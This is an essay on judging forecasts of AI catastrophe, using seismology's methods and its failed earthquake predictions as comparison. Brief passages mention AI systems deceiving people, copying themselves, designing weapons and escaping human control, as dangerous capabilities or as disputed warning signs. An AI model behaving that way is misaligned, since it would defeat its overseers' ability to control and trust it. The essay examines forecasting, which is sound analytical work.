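# Judging AI Catastrophe Forecasts When No Catastrophe Has Happened: What Seismology Can and Cannot Lend

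## What do AI catastrophe forecasts say, and why are they hard to judge?

An AI catastrophe forecast gives the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a very large harm, such as killing a tenth of humanity or everyone, within a stated time. AI researchers, company executives and panels of forecasters have published such probabilities for years, often calling them p(doom). In September 2026, a public quarrel about them reached lawmakers and investors.

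Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys at intervals, gave much lower figures. Their median answer for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

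Nobody can check which forecast is right, because no such catastrophe has happened. Seismologists face a milder version of this problem when they estimate the chance of violent shaking at a dam or nuclear plant where it has never occurred. Engineers use those estimates to decide what the structure must withstand. Seismologists have spent decades developing ways to calculate such chances, record their disagreements and test the results, which raises the question of whether people judging AI forecasts can use the same methods.

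The comparison is severely limited, though. Seismometers pick up many thousands of earthquakes a year, about fifteen of them of magnitude 7 or more. Seismologists lack records of the rarest and largest events at a particular place, whereas AI forecasters have no record of any event of the kind they forecast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same point with asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones, but that there is no such series for AI. Smaller AI harms do exist, and the economist and columnist Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that they "might well tell us something about larger risks". To draw that inference, someone would first have to show that a chatbot scandal and the end of civilisation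 are the same kind of event, as a tremor and a great earthquake are.

### What the numbers refer to

In seismology, a prediction is a yes-or-no statement, for example, that a magnitude 7 earthquake will strike a particular stretch of fault before the end of June. A forecast gives the same event a probability, such as 2%. If no such earthquake strikes by then, the prediction was wrong, but the forecast was not obviously wrong. All the AI figures above are forecasts. A forecast must still specify a date and an event that two people who disagree would both recognise if it happened.

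Hubinger's 10% forecast has a defined event, the death of every human, and a deadline, September 2036. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But readers cannot tell whether the 10% already allows for the chance of countermeasures, such as someone finding a plan or governments stepping in. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how the extinction would happen.

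Amodei's forecast has no defined event or date. Asked on stage for his p(doom), he gave a 25% chance of things going very badly and a 75% chance of their going very well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specializes in careful forecasting questions, described this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It linked to the Axios article, in which Amodei's quoted words mention neither extinction nor decades. Hubinger's forecast has also been misreported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and changes his deadline to 2030.

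The word "doom" can refer to different events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, warned that month of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That is a different event again, and Christiano did not give a probability for it.

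The survey organisations define catastrophe more precisely. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines it as AI directly causing the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, or about 800 million people. The institute did not specify a policy response, so each expert had to account for the response they expected. It did specify the pace of AI progress in some versions of the question. In the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

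The institute also puts such questions to four leading language models and publishes the median as the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). In September 2026, that median was 0.47% by 2030, close to the human experts' forecast, and 6% by 2050, three times the experts' forecast. The four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, so they also agree too little to add much support.

Only one large study states its countermeasures outright. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise. Their 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI harm over the five years to late 2030, under two assumptions. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If they adopt "pragmatic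 mitigations", five of the 24 stay above 10% and all of them stay above 5%. The highest figure, 21.5%, belongs to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves. (The categories overlap, so nobody should add them up.)

| Forecaster | Probability | Event | Horizon | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | death of all humans | ten years | no assumption given |
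| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | no assumption given |
| LEAP experts, median, May–June 2026 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | over 10% of people die within five years, AI the direct cause | 2030, 2050, 2100 | left to each expert's expectation |
| AIRO, median of four language models, September 2026 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | at least 10% of people die, AI the proximate cause | 2030, 2050, 2100 | no policy fixed in the headline figures |
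| Saeri and colleagues' experts, mean, late 2025 | 21.5% | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, from dangerous capabilities | late 2030 | existing practice only |

The two groups of experts gave very different forecasts for roughly the period to 2030, 21.5% and 0.3%. Much of the gap comes from how severe an event had to be to count. LEAP's experts also considered a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Their median for that event by 2050 was 62%, compared with 2% for the larger one. They gave a one in four chance that the smaller event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives about 15%. Multiplying medians is a rough method, and 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, but 15% is at least fairly close to 21.5%.

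Hubinger and the median LEAP expert do disagree, and adjusting for the differences between their forecasts widens the gap rather than narrowing it. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, so the LEAP median for that date should fall somewhere between 0.3% and 2%. But that median is for the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which includes extinction and less severe catastrophes. The median LEAP expert's figure for extinction alone by 2036 must therefore be below 2%, and probably well below. Hubinger's figure for extinction is at least five times higher.

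### Hazard and risk

Seismologists distinguish hazard from risk, two words that people often use interchangeably. Hazard is the chance of a dangerous event of a given strength, regardless of what it would damage. Risk is the chance of a given loss, which depends on the hazard, what is exposed to it, and how fragile those things are. Identical faults under an empty desert and a city of brick houses present the same hazard, but the risk is close to zero in the desert and may be very high in the city.

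Nearly all the AI figures are statements of risk in this sense, because the forecasters estimate deaths or financial losses. A statement of hazard would give the chance of an earlier event, such as people losing control of an AI system of a certain power by a certain date. Christiano's warning comes closest to that. Two people can agree about the hazard and still differ a hundredfold about the risk. Some LEAP experts, for instance, expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Other forecasters could dispute that while agreeing completely with them about how dangerous the AI systems are.

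Countermeasures also work differently for earthquakes and AI. A city can lower its earthquake risk by strengthening its houses, but it can't change the fault. With AI, people can change the hazard itself by not building a system or by building it differently. A forecast that frightens readers into doing so may help prevent the catastrophe it describes. If the catastrophe then doesn't happen, that isn't evidence that the forecaster was wrong about conditions when the forecast was made. Most published probabilities don't state any assumption about countermeasures, which makes them hard to judge.

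### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to get better forecasts from people was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related fields, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes how participants refined their forecasts and written reasons with teammates over four stages. The institute paid them for writing persuasive reasons as well as for forecasting accurately.

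The organisers could not practically wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best got the reward. The hope is that people who try hard to find the true answer will converge on it, which would make looking for the truth the best way to predict the others' answers. No one knows whether that holds for unprecedented events.

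The organisers asked about two events. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. As in LEAP, forecasters had to make their own assumptions about what governments and companies would do. These were the medians:

| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
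| AI experts, AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The extinction figures that people quote, 3% and 0.38%, don't show how much forecasts varied within each group. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more for extinction by 2100 and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, so the middle half of the expert group spans a factor of 48. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was only 1%, and the lower quartile was too close to zero to read on the organisers' graph. The expert median also comes from just 29 people, who were not a random sample. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that about half the experts had dropped out, against a fifth of the superforecasters.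 Another quoted the organisers' finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that four months of paid argument between AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, that the AI experts' median forecast of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, and the ratio fell from twelve to about eight. Karger was reluctant to credit persuasion even for that, since the news was changing at the same time. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and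 do so more freely when any embarrassment would be further in the future. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but unremarkable short-range ones.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the short-range questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This supports the worried side only a little. Underestimating how fast language models would improve on mathematics tests is relevant to when powerful AI will arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether it will then kill people. Most of the disagreement was about whether it will kill people, since both camps in a later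 study thought powerful AI very likely by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which 22 people from the two extremes of opinion worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The organisers then asked about a thousand-year period and a broader set of outcomes, including AI-related disasters that at least halve the population and badly damage human wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. The gap between the groups fell from a factor of more than 160 to about 1.3, which means that much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

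Karger found that the public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the question was asked. The organisers surveyed several hundred people, whose median probability for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. When the organisers asked the same people again, this time with a list of eight or ten rare events and their true probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. Suggestion surely explains some of the drop, because in a follow-up without the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest number listed. Still, the first answer had no better basis than the second. Karger had not then tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. They are more used to small probabilities and would presumably move less, but the public's median fell by a factor of 600,000, so even a much smaller shift could be large.

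### Two ways of being unsure

Seismologists distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which two coins can illustrate. One coin is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Before the first toss, the right probability of heads is 50% for both coins, but the uncertainty is of a different kind in each case. With the fair coin, it lies in the tossing, and a thousand tosses will not remove it. Seismologists call this aleatory variability, meaning the variation in outcomes that remains within a given model and that they treat as chance. The uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic, meaning that it is about which model or value is right, and a single toss resolves it. For an earthquake, whether a fault can produce a magnitude 8 at all is an epistemic question. If it can, the uncertainty about the year of the next one is aleatory.

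A 10% forecast of AI catastrophe could express chance in the world (aleatory uncertainty), lack of knowledge about it (epistemic uncertainty), or a mixture. One person might think that every decade with advanced AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Another might think there is a 10% chance that the pessimists' theory is right, in which case catastrophe within the decade is certain, and a 90% chance that it is wrong and no catastrophe will ever happen. After one decade without a catastrophe, the first person should forecast 10% again for the next, and the second should forecast zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a 10% p(doom) inside the laboratories as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, which sounds mostly epistemic. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN, as Scribner reports,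 that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### Grading a forecast

There are good methods for judging ordinary forecasts, and one is to check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, those to which she gives 30% happen about three times in ten, and so on. If a weather forecaster says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred mornings and it rains on about thirty of those days, her forecasts are well calibrated. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning, regardless of the conditions, will also be well calibrated.

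Scoring rules also give better scores to forecasters who can tell wet days from dry ones. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. The Brier score is (p − x)², averaged over all the forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both scores. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

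Both rules are proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is 10%. If she reports 10%, her expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090. Reporting 1% to seem calm would worsen it to 0.098, and reporting 20% to seem prudent would worsen it to 0.100.

Now take two people who forecast a single AI catastrophe over a single decade. Anna says 10% and Ben says 0.1%. These are their scores in either event:

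| | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (10%) | 0.010000 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Ben (0.1%) | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.908 |

If the decade passes without a catastrophe, Ben's Brier score will be better than Anna's by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ben gave that outcome a probability of 0.999 and Anna gave it 0.9, so it favours his forecast by a factor of only 1.11. An onlooker who began the decade undecided between them, at 50% each, should end it 52.6% in favour of Ben. If a catastrophe happened instead, the same onlooker should end up 99% in favour of Anna, because she had given it a hundred times the probability that Ben had.

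Repeated forecasts would help, as they do in judging weather forecasters, but collecting enough of them would take centuries. The evidence would reach twenty to one in Ben's favour only after Anna and Ben had repeated their forecasts through 29 quiet decades in a row, with each decade an independent trial. Ben can also outscore Anna in a single decade without being right. If her 10% is exactly correct, nine decades in ten will pass without a catastrophe, and Ben will outscore her in all of those.

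Extinction forecasts are also hard to judge because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Harford observes that the usual remedy for vague prophets, which is to set a deadline and wait, is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. The only result anyone could record is that extinction has not happened, which always favours the lower probability. Trusting whichever forecaster has the better record on elections and inflation may not help either, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating very small probabilities.

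## Why did seismologists stop trying to predict individual earthquakes?

Yes-or-no predictions are much easier to grade than probabilities, and in the 1970s many seismologists expected to make them routinely within a decade. The governments of the United States, China, Japan and the Soviet Union all funded prediction programmes. *The complex dynamics of earthquake fault systems* (Rundle, Stein and colleagues, 2021) traces the optimism to two ideas. Laboratory rock samples change before they break, so the ground might show similar changes, called precursors, before an earthquake. Strain builds up again on a fault after each large earthquake, so a stretch that has long been quiet might be due for another.

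In 1975, researchers reported that the ground along the San Andreas fault near Palmdale, California, had risen by 30 to 45 centimetres. The director of the US Geological Survey (USGS) said a great earthquake might follow within a decade and kill up to 12,000 people. No such earthquake came, and the uplift, known as the "Palmdale Bulge", turned out to be almost entirely surveying error. The bending of light in air had made hills look too low. As surveyors shortened their sight lines from one survey to the next, the error shrank and the hills seemed to grow.

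### Haicheng and Tangshan

The best evidence for prediction came from China. On the evening of 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake wrecked Haicheng, a city of 90,000 in the northeast. The government announced that its scientists had predicted the earthquake and saved thousands of lives. An article from the USGS called this "an extraordinary achievement" and suggested there might otherwise have been 100,000 casualties.

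Later accounts are messier. According to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*, local officials had spent the winter collecting reports of tilting ground, strange animal behaviour and changes in well water, some of which turned out to be caused by irrigation. In December 1974, after a magnitude 5.2 shock, the provincial earthquake office predicted another of about magnitude 5 by 5 January. It never came, and 600 oil workers missed work because of the false alarm. Small earthquakes became more frequent on 1 February. There had been 33 by 3 February, and a magnitude 5.1 shock struck the next morning. Only some officials ordered evacuations, but many people went outdoors anyway. In one village, a film projectionist showed movies in the open air to lure people out of their houses. The main shock came at 7:36 that evening.

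In 2006, an international group of scientists who had examined the records reported that there had been no official short-term prediction. Individual scientists had made predictions, but the group concluded that "it was the foreshocks alone" that led to the final warnings and evacuations, according to That's *This Day in History*. The group put the deaths at 2,041, in a region of about a million people. *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) cites an official Chinese publication that gives 1,328. Both figures are far higher than the "very few" deaths in the first reports. The time of day also limited deaths, because the most dangerous buildings were schools, offices and shops, which were mostly empty by then.

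The evacuations did save lives, but a method that relies on foreshocks has limited use. Rundle and colleagues estimate that foreshocks precede only about a quarter of major earthquakes. Foreshocks also look like other small earthquakes, so nobody can be sure that a tremor is a foreshock until the larger earthquake happens.

At 3:42 a.m. on 28 July 1976, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake levelled Tangshan and killed at least 240,000 people. It had no foreshocks. Amateur observers there had noted some anomalies, but officials gave no warning. The following month, a warning in Guangdong province led people to sleep in tents for two months, but no earthquake came. Together, Haicheng and the other three cases amount to one success, one missed earthquake and two false alarms, a weaker record than Haicheng alone suggests. Foreign scientists have not been able to assess the rest of the Chinese record.

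### Parkfield

American seismologists chose a more controlled test near Parkfield, a tiny settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, averaging about 22. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) proposed that the same patch of fault broke in the same way each time, when steadily growing stress reached a fixed breaking point. In their model, an earthquake could occasionally come early if something triggered it, but not late.

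They treated 1934 as an early one. It kept its place in the count, but they left its date out when they fitted a straight line to the others:

T = 1836.2 + 21.71n

Here T is the year and n is the earthquake's number in the series, so 1857 is n = 1 and 1966 is n = 6. For n = 7, the line gives early 1988. Bakun and Lindh calculated a 95% margin of error of 5.2 years either way and concluded that the earthquake should come before 1993.

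The 95% figure was only as reliable as the model. In their endnotes, Bakun and Lindh conceded that the interval had very limited significance because it was based on so few dates, and they reported two lower figures. One assumed that earthquakes strike at random at the average rate, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−8.2/21.9), or 31%, over the 8.2 years to spring 1993. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, Savage (1991) gave another estimate that did not depend on a special explanation for 1934.

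| Basis of the estimate | Chance of the earthquake by early 1993 |
|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh, regular model without the 1934 date | 95% |
| Bakun and Lindh, separate analysis of long-term probabilities | 67% |
| Savage, "less-contrived" forecast | 60%, give or take 20 points |
| Bakun and Lindh, random timing at the average rate | 31% |

Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, argued that the mistake was to ignore these plainer explanations of the same dates. A panel that reviewed the experiment agreed, writing in USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* that the original prediction should have allowed for the chance that the model was wrong. A seismologist who in 1985 gave equal weight to the regular model and to random timing would have put the probability at 63% (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 31%) instead of 95%.

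The USGS and the state of California installed more than twenty networks of instruments to catch any precursors. They also agreed on a scale of alerts. In October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 shock set off the highest level, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. State officials alerted local governments in less than an hour, reporters gathered outside the Parkfield Cafe, and the three days passed quietly. A second alert at the same level, in November 1993, ended the same way. (Two such misses do not discredit the 37%. If it was right, there was a 40% chance that both windows would be quiet.)

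The predicted window closed in January 1993 without the earthquake. By then, most estimates of its probability were around 10% a year. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, at magnitude 6, in the middle of the instruments. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) found no obvious precursors and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

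Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake was not the predicted one arriving late. It differed in character from the one Bakun and Lindh had described, and a simple model of chance would have led people to expect something like it. The estimate of 10% a year fared better. It implied a 29% chance of waiting from the start of 1993 until at least September 2004, so the delay was unremarkable.

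### Browning's earthquake

While seismologists were waiting for an earthquake at Parkfield, Iben Browning frightened much of the Midwest with an earthquake prediction. Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology and no training in seismology, said there was a 50% chance of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake in the New Madrid region, around southeastern Missouri, between 1 and 5 December 1990. He believed that unusually strong tides in the solid Earth would trigger it. Nearly all seismologists rejected this.

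Browning's reputation rested partly on supposedly having predicted an earlier earthquake. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* recounts that a Memphis newspaper introduced him as "a scientist who correctly predicted October's San Francisco earthquake". The newspaper's article also quoted experts who disagreed, but the story spread anyway.

Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) described the effects of one failed prediction in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*. Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance. Schools closed, and up to 40,000 students in the state missed classes on 3 December. Staff at emergency agencies and universities spent months answering frightened callers and correcting rumours. About thirty television and radio vans came to New Madrid, but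 the predicted earthquake did not happen. Some of the response probably did good, since the region does have a real earthquake hazard and people learned how to prepare.

Browning's claim gave a probability, so it was strictly a forecast, and a quiet week in Missouri could not refute it. Such a week was only twice as likely for someone who had given the earthquake practically no chance as it was for Browning. But Browning had also given odds of roughly 50% for earthquakes in Tokyo and near San Francisco. David Stewart, an academic supporter, reported an 87% chance that at least one of the three would happen, which is the chance of getting at least one head in three independent coin tosses. None of them happened, and that counts against Browning by a factor of about eight. Stewart added that Browning was virtually certain of a major earthquake somewhere in a wide band of northern latitudes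 on or about 3 December. Spence and colleagues found that no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck anywhere on Earth from 25 November to 10 December.

### Why precursors worked only in hindsight

Researchers have reported thousands of precursors, including radon in groundwater, electrical signals, changes in the speed of seismic waves and restless animals. Geller and colleagues point out that researchers generally reported them only after the earthquake. They had no objective definition of an anomaly, so a rise in a well's water level could count before one earthquake and a fall before the next. Often only one station had recorded the signal. In Greece, some of the electrical signals that one group used for its predictions came from industry.

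Such a search can easily succeed by chance. Suppose a region has twenty instruments, and each independently behaves oddly in one month out of ten for reasons unrelated to earthquakes. The chance that at least one behaves oddly in any given month is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Researchers who look back over the month before an earthquake will usually find a "precursor". They would find one just as often in a month that no earthquake followed, but they have no reason to look there. To learn whether the anomalies predict earthquakes, they would have to count the false alarms and missed earthquakes, and compare the successes with what chance would produce.

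A group of prediction researchers tried to set standards for earthquake precursors. They invited colleagues to nominate precursors and asked them to define the anomaly precisely, show that more than one station had detected it, and disclose failures as well as successes. None of the 31 nominations fully met these criteria. Geller and colleagues reasonably assume that the nominations were the best candidates available. Kagan (1997), in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, concluded that random noise could explain the reported cases.

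The remedy is a prospective test, in which the researcher fixes the forecast and the rules for grading it before the data exist. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, call this the gold standard. They also found that only 66.9% of 141 studies that used machine learning to forecast earthquakes compared the results with any baseline. In one prominent case, researchers used a neural network with 13,000 parameters to forecast where aftershocks would strike, and critics matched its results with a two-parameter model.

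### Is prediction impossible?

Geller and colleagues also had a physical argument against prediction. Earthquakes come in a continuous range of sizes, with progressively fewer at larger sizes, and the same mathematical pattern holds for all but the very largest. To them, this suggests that the crust is always close to failure and that any small earthquake has some chance of cascading into a large one, so large earthquakes don't begin in a special state that scientists could recognise beforehand and use to predict them. Whether a small earthquake grows depends on far more details of stress and rock, over a large volume, than anyone could measure, and no existing theory could turn those measurements into a prediction.

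The main problem, the seismologist Lucy Jones told Science Friday, is that nobody knows why one rupture stops after ten centimetres and another runs for ten kilometres. Scientists might learn to detect whatever decides the size if it is present at the start. But if the size depends on what the rupture runs into along the way, no instrument can find that information before the earthquake begins, because it does not exist yet.

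Others thought Geller and colleagues had gone too far. Wyss, in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, likened them to the experts who said nobody could reach India by sailing west, and argued that at least some earthquakes may be predictable. Jackson and Kagan (1997), in *Cannot earthquakes be predicted?*, responded to other critics, who wanted work to continue on the physics of rupture and on statistical tests of prediction claims. According to Zhang and colleagues, a Russian group has submitted its method to real-time testing every six months since 1992.

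More recently, *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) pooled the anomalies that Chinese observers had reportedly recorded before the two earthquakes, from well levels to ground currents. The pooled anomalies became more frequent as the earthquakes approached. Pooling is better than picking out one strange well because it leaves less room to select the anomalies that fit. But the two earthquakes are famous cases chosen afterwards, and they don't show how often anomalies accelerate without an earthquake following. Observers who were on alert may also have reported more anomalies.

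Geller and colleagues argued that a century of failed attempts made the next one unlikely to succeed, and that it would be unwise to spend heavily on watching for precursors. They did not claim to have proved prediction impossible, and foreshocks show that earthquakes are not completely unpredictable, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds.

### What replaced prediction

Most seismologists now estimate probabilities over long periods. Geller and colleagues recommended estimating earthquake activity over 30 to 100 years and how strongly the ground will shake. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know what shaking it is likely to undergo during its life, not the year of the earthquake. Rundle and colleagues think that forecasts of when a fault will next break are accurate to within a hundred years at best, which is too imprecise for planning an evacuation but still useful for writing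 a building code.

Seismologists also make short-term forecasts, because one earthquake raises the chance of others nearby. Even a very large increase can leave the probability low. At 10% a year, the chance of the Parkfield earthquake in an ordinary 72 hours was about 0.09%, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about 9%. The 37% alert, a rise of more than four hundred times, was exceptional. The lowest alert level went off about a hundred times between 1985 and 1993. Seismologists have since tested similar forecasts against earthquakes that happened after the forecasts were made, notably in California.

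### Lessons for forecasts about AI

Anyone who names a year for an AI disaster risks repeating the Parkfield mistake. The year usually comes from a model, such as a trend in AI capabilities extended to some threshold, plus an assumption about what happens then. A probability calculated from that model is too confident unless it also allows for the model being wrong. When the Parkfield window closed without the predicted earthquake, that was evidence against the idea that earthquakes there came at regular intervals, but the earthquake remained about as likely as before. Similarly, if the predicted year of an AI disaster passes without one, people should trust the model less, but they should not conclude that the danger has gone. A forecaster who then moves the date should explain what was wrong with the model, because otherwise no outcome will ever count against it.

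Lists of warning signs are open to the same criticism as earthquake precursors. Anyone who calls deceptive behaviour by AI systems a sign of coming catastrophe needs to specify how much deception, in what share of which tests, and how soon the catastrophe should follow. Researchers who examine a system in enough ways will nearly always find something alarming, just as at least one of twenty instruments will nearly always give an odd reading. Since there has been no AI catastrophe, nobody can calculate how often any sign precedes one. If one does happen, people will easily find signs that came before it. A sign can still be useful without being a precursor. Finding that an AI system can design a weapon shows that a particular harm is possible, much as finding a new fault shows that an earthquake is possible at that place, but neither finding indicates when to expect it.

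A claim can have a probability attached and still be untestable. Browning's forecast was poor science, but it named a region, a range of magnitudes and five days, so everyone could agree on whether the earthquake had happened. Amodei's forecast of a 25% chance of things going very badly is too vague for people to agree on whether things did go very badly. Browning's case is also a reason to ask any forecaster who is famous for one correct call about AI for a full list of earlier calls, including the wrong ones.

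The comparison fails in one important respect because AI developers can change the process they are forecasting, while the seismologists at Parkfield could only wait. Developers can run a system thousands of times, test it in staged situations and alter it before release, so they may learn things about its failures that no seismologist can learn about a fault. But a catastrophe would also depend on users, rival companies and governments, whose behavior nobody can rerun, so this testing doesn't make one predictable.

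The same power makes warnings harder to grade. The Haicheng earthquake happened despite the evacuations and confirmed the warnings, but a warning that helps prevent an AI catastrophe will look like a false alarm. One way to avoid this is to forecast what will happen if the developer releases a particular system with particular safeguards. If the developer then withholds the system, the forecast should count as neither a success nor a false alarm.

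## How does seismic hazard analysis compute the chance of shaking that a site has never felt?

An engineer designing a dam wants to know how often the ground beneath it will shake hard enough to damage it. Such shaking is so rare that measuring its rate directly would take thousands of years of records at the site. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, explains that engineers often assess floods from direct observation, but that no site has enough observations of earthquake shaking to do the same. Seismologists therefore calculate the rate from how often earthquakes of each size happen in the region and how strongly such earthquakes have shaken the ground elsewhere. This method is called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA).

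The American engineer C. Allin Cornell set out its basic form. Seismologists at the time often gave engineers a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity of shaking. Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, objected that nobody had properly defined such figures, and that even a well-defined one doesn't tell an engineer how quickly the danger falls as the shaking gets stronger. Without knowing that, she can't weigh the cost of a stronger dam against the added safety. Cornell wanted to give her a hazard curve, a graph of how often the shaking at her site will exceed each level. (He called this "risk", but in today's terms it is hazard.)

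Designing a building for the worst case is difficult because it's hard to say what the worst case is. Baker points out that in parts of the eastern United States, one can reasonably imagine a magnitude 7.5 or 8 earthquake directly beneath a building, though very rarely. Even an earthquake of that size in that place could shake the ground more or less violently, so someone can always propose a worse case. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) includes these extreme events and accounts for how often each is expected to occur.

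### Where the earthquakes come from

The analyst first lists every source of earthquakes that could damage the site. Some sources are known faults. Where the faults are hidden, the analyst draws an area and usually assumes earthquakes are equally likely anywhere inside it.

A source can go on the list even if it has never produced a recorded earthquake. Cornell used the example of an invented site on a sediment-covered plain, with two visible faults to the northwest. Nobody had recorded an earthquake on the nearer fault, but it resembled the farther one geologically, so he gave it the same rate per kilometre. The nearer fault accounts for about 40% of the rate of strong ground acceleration at the site, and the farther one for less than 3% because of its distance. Much of the computed rate therefore depends on the judgement that the two faults are alike.

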